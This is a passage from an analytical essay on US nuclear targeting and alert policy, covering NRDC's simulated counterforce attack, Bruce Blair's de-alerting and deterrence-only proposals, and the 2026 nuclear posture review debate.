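NRDC's researchers also tried to reconstruct part of the plan. They built a database of almost 7,000 Russian sites from treaty data, maps and satellite photographs, and combined it with published formulas for the effects of nuclear weapons. They then simulated an attack on Russia's nuclear forces, modeled on what they understood to be one of the SIOP's major options. The attack excluded heavily populated areas and targeted missile silos, bases for mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, warhead storage sites, weapons factories and communications.

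The larger version of the attack in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* used 1,289 warheads. Of these, 720 went to the 360 silos, two for each. In the model, this would severely damage all but 24 silos. Adding a third warhead for each silo, 360 in all, would destroy only seven more. A high damage goal can therefore inflate an arsenal, because the last few percent of the targets require so many weapons.

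Fallout caused many of the deaths, because warheads have to explode at or near the ground to destroy a hardened silo, and such explosions throw up radioactive debris. The researchers ran 288 variations of the silo attack, covering each month of the year, different winds, four kinds of shelter and two assumptions about the warheads. The worst month was June, when the wind carried fallout from one missile field straight toward Moscow. For the whole attack, they estimated a likely range of 8 to 12 million deaths, and 11 to 17 million casualties including the injured.

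If the simulation is about right, the United States could have attacked Russia's nuclear forces with about half of the 2,500 warheads the chiefs wanted to keep. The rest would have been for conventional forces, leaders, industry, other countries and reserves. Counterforce was thus a large part of the case for 2,500, but probably not all of it.

The simulation's assumptions favored the attacker, however. Its results for the silos match those expected if every warhead arrived. Two of the most accurate American warheads together had a 92.5 percent chance of destroying one of the hardest silos, but if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the figure would drop to about 88 percent. The simulation also assumed that the Russian missiles were still in their silos, which would be true in an American first strike but much less so in retaliation. NRDC pointed out the same problem in the real plan,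 as William Odom had in 1979.

### The case for de-alerting

Cutting the number of warheads would not by itself slow a launch. In their *Scientific American* article *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) pointed out that even if START III succeeded, half of the remaining warheads could still be ready to fire within minutes. They wanted the United States and Russia to "de-alert" their missiles by making physical or procedural changes so that a launch would take hours or days.

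They began with a false alarm on January 25, 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like it might be a missile from an American submarine, and for the first time aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase for emergency use. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for responding, officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American scientific probe launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

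Blair and his co-authors traced the danger to targeting, as Blair had in his work on the Cold War. Both countries still planned to answer a surprise attack by hitting the full range of the other's military targets, so both relied on launch on warning. Russia was under more pressure to launch quickly than the United States because it usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea, most of its mobile missiles sat in garages, and only a third of its modern warning radars worked. The United States added to that pressure by aiming accurate warheads at Russian silos, even though Russia's failing sensors made a quick launch more dangerous.

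They therefore proposed that the United States take the first step by standing down the weapons that most threatened Russia's missiles. It would put the warheads of its 50 MX missiles into storage, along with the 400 most powerful submarine warheads. Crews would pin open the safety switches of the Minuteman missiles, so that someone would have to enter each silo before its missile could fire. Submarines at sea would need at least a day to get ready to launch. Up to 576 warheads would still be hidden at sea, enough to deter an attack but too few to cover a target list of thousands.

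Taking weapons off alert had a precedent in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert within days. Mikhail Gorbachev reciprocated a week later by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles.

A well-known objection is that in a crisis each side might rush to put its missiles back on alert, and the one that finished first might be tempted to strike before the other was ready. The 576 warheads at sea are a fairly good answer for the United States, since Russia could not find and destroy the submarines even if they needed a day to fire. The answer is weaker for Russia, which under the proposal would have had as few as 128 warheads hidden at sea and nine on mobile launchers in the field. Verification was also difficult, because although inspectors could check silos, the article conceded that neither country could tell how ready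 the other's submarines were without elaborate new arrangements.

### Why de-targeting saved no time

Clinton and Yeltsin had already made one gesture in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. American land-based missiles were set to fly to the far northern oceans instead, and Russian ones were set to a "zero flight plan." Crews could still launch as quickly as before, so the change did not amount to de-alerting. They had always had to enter the number of a war plan before firing, which selected each missile's target from the files in its computer. After 1994, the same step would replace the ocean with the old targets.

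Blair and colleagues wrote that, despite the pledge, a Russian missile launched by accident and without instructions would automatically revert to its wartime target.

### "Hair-trigger alert" in 2007

Ten years later, on October 9, 2007, the American government's disarmament representative, Christina Rocca, told a United Nations committee that American nuclear forces "are not and have never been on 'hair-trigger alert.'" She said the forces gave the president "maximum decision time and flexibility," and that many safeguards existed against accidental or unauthorized launch.

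Blair (2007), in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, replied four days later. He called the first two statements wrong and the third misleading, and estimated that the United States had 1,382 warheads ready for immediate launch and Russia 1,272. He also set out how long each step of an American launch on warning would take:

| Step | Blair's estimate |
|---|---|
| Warning crews make a first assessment of the sensor data | 3 minutes |
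| The duty officer in Omaha briefs the president | about 30 seconds |
| The president decides | typically 12 minutes, sometimes far less |
| Minuteman crews carry out the order | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Submarine crews carry out the order | 12 minutes |

The steps up to the Minuteman launch would fit within the 30-minute flight of a missile from Russia, with some time left to gather the president's advisers and transmit the order. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes. The first three steps alone would take that long, so the president's 12 minutes would shrink to a few. The assessment could also take longer than planned. In the two major American false alarms, Blair wrote, crews needed eight minutes to sort out the contradictory data, and their superiors relieved them of duty for taking that long.

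Part of the disagreement was over the term "hair trigger." A gun with a hair trigger can go off at a touch, but American missiles needed a valid order and crews to carry it out. Blair accepted that both countries had very strict safeguards against unauthorized launch. He used the term to describe the speed of the process and the pressure to decide, and his case was stronger on those points. It is hard to see how a posture that includes vulnerable silo missiles could give a president "maximum" time. Rocca's denial was also awkward for her administration, because George W. Bush had campaigned in 2000 on removing as many weapons as possible from "high-alert, hair-trigger status."

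Blair went too far, however, in describing the forces as simply "geared" to launch on warning. His timetable shows that the United States could fire within minutes, but not that a president in 2007 would have had to. His evidence of pressure on the president came mainly from Butler, whose command had ended in 1994.

General Joseph Ralston, Blair's other military source and then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, raised a problem for de-alerting. He wrote in a July 1997 paper for Blair and former senator Sam Nunn that it "extends launch time, but does not reduce need to 'launch on warning.'" De-alerted missiles would still depend on a command system that might not survive the first explosions. Blair quoted Ralston to show how strong the pressure to launch on warning was. But the quote also counts against the claim in Blair's 1997 article that, with missiles off alert, leaders "would have to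 wait out any alarm" before deciding how to respond.

De-alerting would still have given a president time to cancel a launch ordered in response to a false alarm. Minuteman missiles on alert would launch within two minutes of the order, and nobody could call them back. If crews needed 24 hours to launch them, the error would become obvious within half an hour, when the supposed enemy warheads failed to arrive, and the president could cancel the order over intact communications.

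## Blair's shorter target list and the debate up to 2026

In employment guidance issued in June 2013, Barack Obama told the Pentagon to pursue a cut of up to one-third in deployed strategic weapons from the level set by New START. That 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, so the full cut would have left a little over 1,000. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the guidance also called for a smaller role for nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear attacks.

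The instructions on targeting changed less. The Pentagon's public report on the guidance said the United States would keep significant counterforce capabilities. It ruled out minimum deterrence, a policy of keeping only enough weapons to threaten unacceptable retaliation. Because a surprise attack had become much less likely, planners were to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while preserving the ability to do it.

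Blair thought this changed very little. In *MAD Fiction*, he complained that the guidance kept high launch readiness and the option to launch on warning when nobody knew how exposed the missiles were to hackers. In the 1990s, a secret Pentagon investigation had found that outsiders could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. Blair didn't mention the instruction to reduce the role of launch under attack, but it had little visible effect. Five years later, he and his co-authors estimated that 95 percent of the 400 Minuteman missiles were still ready for immediate launch.

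The target list shrank anyway, partly because planners changed their methods. Kristensen and colleagues quote the preamble to OPLAN 8010-12, which describes disabling an enemy "system" while leaving some of its parts untouched. They consider this approach, known as nodal targeting, an important reason why the United States could cut its deployed warheads. Blair, who had counted 2,260 vital targets in Russia in 2000, put the number of Russian aimpoints at 975 in 2018. (The real fall was smaller, since the first figure counts targets and the second aimpoints.)

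### What Blair would remove

In September 2018, Blair and colleagues published *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* as an alternative to the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, the public statement of nuclear policy that each administration since 1994 has issued. They proposed a "deterrence-only" posture, under which the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, would not target enemy nuclear forces even in retaliation, and would keep no missiles ready for immediate launch.

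They estimated that the existing plan had about 1,500 aimpoints, including secondary ones. Their proposal started from the priority aimpoints, which numbered about 905. The table adds up their figures for Russia, China and North Korea, leaving out Iran.

| Category | All aimpoints | Priority aimpoints | Deterrence-only list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces and other weapons of mass destruction | 715 | 460 | 0 |
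| War-sustaining industry | 520 | 292 | 292 |
| Leadership | 270 | 153 | 153 |
| Total | 1,505 | 905 | 445 |

Blair said his proposal would halve the target list, which is right if the starting point is 905 targets. It would remove about 70 percent of the full 1,505.

Blair estimated all of these numbers himself, and some look more like rules of thumb than counts. He gives Russia and China 250 industrial aimpoints each, 136 of them priorities, although their economies are very different. In both countries, exactly 55 percent of the leadership aimpoints are priorities. The totals may still be about right, but they don't look copied from a war plan.

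The 445 remaining aimpoints would cover leadership facilities, oil refineries, pipelines, power plants, metal works, and banking, communications and transport networks. Blair's examples include the refinery at Omsk and the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. Blair and his co-authors argued that none of these targets is time-urgent and that a president would therefore lose little by waiting a day before destroying them.

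This reasoning is less convincing for the leadership targets. Leaders can leave their offices, so an attacker who wants to stop them from giving orders has a reason to strike early. Blair and his co-authors acknowledged that strikes on the 246 Russian aimpoints they kept "would constitute a decapitation threat" and paralyze the Russian military. They also reported that senior Russian officers feared a sudden decapitating strike from about 270 American warheads on alert. They proposed keeping every submarine 24 to 72 hours from being able to fire. That would rule out a surprise attack, but once crews readied the submarines in a crisis, Russia would again face more than 270 warheads.

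They also did not calculate how much damage was needed to deter Russia. They arrived at 445 by deleting one category from the existing plan. They noted that 246 was close to the 270 Russian targets that a former senior American official considered sufficient, but that official is unnamed and spoke to Blair privately. Elsewhere in the report, they suggested that fewer than a dozen aimpoints might be enough.

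### From aimpoints to submarines

Blair and his co-authors assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could cover 30 percent of the aimpoints, leaving 70 percent for nuclear weapons:

deterrence-only: 0.7 × 445 ≈ 312 aimpoints

existing strategy: 0.7 × 905 ≈ 634 aimpoints

The Navy plans to build 12 new Columbia-class submarines. Each can carry 16 missiles, and Blair assumed eight warheads per missile, or 128 per submarine. Two submarines at sea would carry 256 warheads, too few for 312 aimpoints, so his plan required three, with 384. The existing strategy would require five at sea, with 640. He added two submarines in port in each case, for fleets of five and seven.

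If the non-nuclear weapons contributed nothing, a deterrence-only strategy would require four submarines at sea and a fleet of six. The existing strategy would require seven at sea, carrying 896 warheads (nine short of 905), and a fleet of ten. In every case, the Navy planned to build more submarines than Blair thought it needed. He would also have retired the Minuteman force by 2028 and kept 40 bombers off alert, with 450 warheads in storage, in case something went wrong with the submarines.

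These calculations leave little room for failed missiles or lost submarines. STRATCOM's old rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints would require 780 warheads for 312 aimpoints, about twice what Blair would keep at sea. Most of his targets are softer than silos and need fewer warheads each, but each missile that fails still loses eight warheads. If an enemy sank one of the three submarines, the other two could not cover the list until a replacement left port. Blair could reply that this hardly matters, since he thought destroying a small fraction of the list would deter any rational leader. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the arithmetic doesn't establish how many submarines deterrence needs.

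The 30 percent figure is also uncertain. The report says conventional weapons can destroy almost anything except very hard targets, such as most missile silos and some command posts. But Blair expected a nuclear war to begin with a conventional one, and the report concedes in a note that those weapons might not survive or be available after a conventional war.

Blair and his co-authors also tested the existing forces against a surprise Russian attack, which they assumed would destroy the bombers and most of the Minuteman missiles. Four submarines could respond at once and others within one to three days. Together they could launch up to 905 warheads, one for each priority aimpoint, without the use of any silo missiles.

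This result weakens Blair's older claim that the plan made rapid launch necessary. According to his own figures, by 2018 the United States could ride out a surprise attack and still cover its priority list. Some of the retaliation would come too late for time-urgent targets, since the four submarines on alert carried only about 400 warheads. But for the rest of the list, the pressure to launch early came mostly from the vulnerable command system and procedures that rushed the president, which a shorter target list would not fix.

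### Aimpoints inside cities

In a note to the January 2020 article "Loose Cannons", Blair wrote that many hundreds of the roughly 1,500 aimpoints lay inside large Russian and Chinese cities. He thought reconciling such a plan with the law of armed conflict took "herculean sleight of mind". Von Hippel found the note after Blair's death and used it as the starting point for an article on whether nuclear weapons should be less lethal. He then found Blair's 2018 estimate of 100 aimpoints in greater Moscow, and concluded that almost all were leadership targets or the transmitters Russian leaders would use to send launch orders.

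Von Hippel's article drew attention to the estimate but did not confirm it independently. The Moscow figure in the 2018 report comes from an article Blair wrote for Politico in 2016.

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish between military targets and civilians, and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage they expect. Obama's guidance required planners to apply both principles, and later administrations have repeated that the United States does not intentionally target civilians. This policy still allows aimpoints in cities. A command post in Moscow can be a lawful target even if destroying it would kill many civilians, depending on the military advantage the attacker expects. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Nixon administration conceded in its 1974 targeting policy that "substantial damage to residential structures and populations may nevertheless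 result".

Some military lawyers go further and invoke belligerent reprisal, the doctrine that an otherwise illegal attack may be lawful if it compels an enemy to stop breaking the law. Blair replied that an all-out retaliation could not do this and would simply be punishment, because it would use up whatever leverage the United States had left.

But Blair's target list has a similar legal problem. He kept the leadership category, so if von Hippel is right about Moscow, most of the 100 aimpoints there would remain. He also kept banks, refineries and power plants, many of them in or near cities, and wrote that "the annihilation of scores of cities" housing such facilities would deter any rational leader. It is hard to call the deaths in those cities incidental when the threat depends on them. The report acknowledges that neither strategy is clearly easier to defend legally, though it argues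 that fewer weapons would do less harm. It also proposes non-nuclear options for urban targets and the ability to withhold nuclear strikes on them.

Attacking only nuclear forces would not spare civilians either, as the NRDC simulation of fallout from strikes on Russian silo fields showed. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the choice between counterforce and threats against an economy is "largely academic" from a humanitarian point of view.

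Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter have proposed another approach that would target only conventional forces and war industry, leaving out both nuclear forces and leaders. This would avoid the decapitation threat in Blair's list, though some targets would still be near cities.

### The case for limiting damage

Blair's proposal assumes that deterrence works. Defenders of counterforce want a plan in case it fails, because destroying enemy warheads on the ground would keep them from hitting American cities. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance gave this reason for keeping counterforce, saying it would "reduce potential adversaries' ability to employ nuclear weapons". The guidance also said the United States did not rely on minimum deterrence.

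Blair and his co-authors thought the aim was unrealistic against Russia. Even after a full surprise attack by the United States, they estimated, Russia would have more than 60 mobile missiles, with about 100 warheads, and could destroy the 100 largest American cities, home to about 62 million people. (Their inputs actually give a slightly lower number. They assumed 90 missiles in the field and that the United States could threaten about 40 percent of them, which leaves 54.)

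A defender of counterforce could accept all this and still argue that a retaliation with 100 warheads, though a catastrophe, would kill far fewer people than one with more than 1,000. Blair's better reply is that his estimate assumes Russia fails to launch its silo missiles before American warheads arrive. He also wrote that commanders in Moscow could fire those missiles within 20 seconds of an order. If they did, the American warheads would destroy empty silos.

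An American counterforce campaign had better prospects against China, which in 2018 had about 200 warheads, most of them stored apart from its missiles. Blair thought such a campaign would still leave at least a dozen American cities exposed. A defender of counterforce would see reducing the danger to a dozen cities as a substantial achievement, but Blair thought it was too little to justify a posture that encouraged both sides to strike first.

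Defenders also argue that counterforce makes American threats more believable. An enemy that could destroy American cities in return may doubt that a president would answer a limited attack by destroying its economy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that those who favor a larger force think an enemy has less reason to escalate after a limited American strike if the United States would come out ahead in an all-out exchange. Blair answered that limited use of nuclear weapons could not be counted on to stay limited. In his experience, American exercises always ended in all-out war with Russia. Exercises are weak evidence of what frightened leaders would do, but the argument for superiority has no better evidence.

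The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review emphasized limited options. It called for a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, arguing that bombers might not get through enemy defenses, and for a new sea-launched cruise missile. Blair and his co-authors countered that the United States already had about 1,000 low-yield weapons and that its bombers could deliver them. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that nuclear deterrence required at least 175 bombers, but Blair's group thought 70 would be enough even for the existing strategy.

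### The 2026 review and China's larger force

Blair and his co-authors expected China's arsenal to stay below 300 weapons for the foreseeable future, but by 2025 outside estimates had reached about 600, and China had built large new fields of missile silos.

The effect on target numbers depends on the strategy. Blair believed that American planners assigned two warheads to every Chinese silo. If so, 100 new silos would add 200 warheads to the requirement for counterforce, and none to the requirement for deterrence-only. (Some of the silos may be empty, but planners who cannot tell which ones would probably have to target them all.)

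The Biden administration's 2024 guidance told the military to update its plans because of growth in other countries' arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues found that, contrary to news reports, the guidance did not shift the focus of planning to China and seemed to leave that decision to the next administration.

The Trump administration announced a new review of nuclear strategy in March 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, previewed the results near Omaha on August 5. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), they said the review would recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes, which probably means more types of tactical weapons. NBC News reported the same day that the review would also give less weight to damage limitation, the requirement that American forces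 be able to stop an enemy's nuclear weapons from reaching the United States.

Colby came close to accepting Blair's point about China. Since both countries have nuclear weapons, he said, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports that he also considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike. A surprise strike is the main scenario in which silo missiles need to be launched within minutes, so this view weakens the case for keeping them on alert, though Colby may not draw that conclusion. He and Blair disagree sharply on limited strikes. Colby wants "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional wars, whereas Blair wanted to withdraw the tactical weapons from Europe and use conventional forces instead.

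The review could greatly affect the size of the arsenal. The Arms Control Association expects that as China's arsenal grows, American strategic forces will become too small to meet the traditional damage-limitation requirement. Dropping the requirement would remove much of the justification for a buildup. Neither official said whether the United States would deploy more strategic warheads to match the combined number of targets in Russia and China.

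Congress is already preparing for a larger force. It has funded reopening missile tubes on existing submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles. New START would have constrained such increases, but its only permitted extension expired in February 2026. One congressional staffer told NBC it was hard to imagine a study "more out of line" with Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent great again.

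The public may not learn how the dispute ends, since Colby said the review was "not designed to be a public-facing review", according to *Pentagon’s secret plan* (2026), nuclear-news' repost of an article by the arms control analyst Joe Cirincione.
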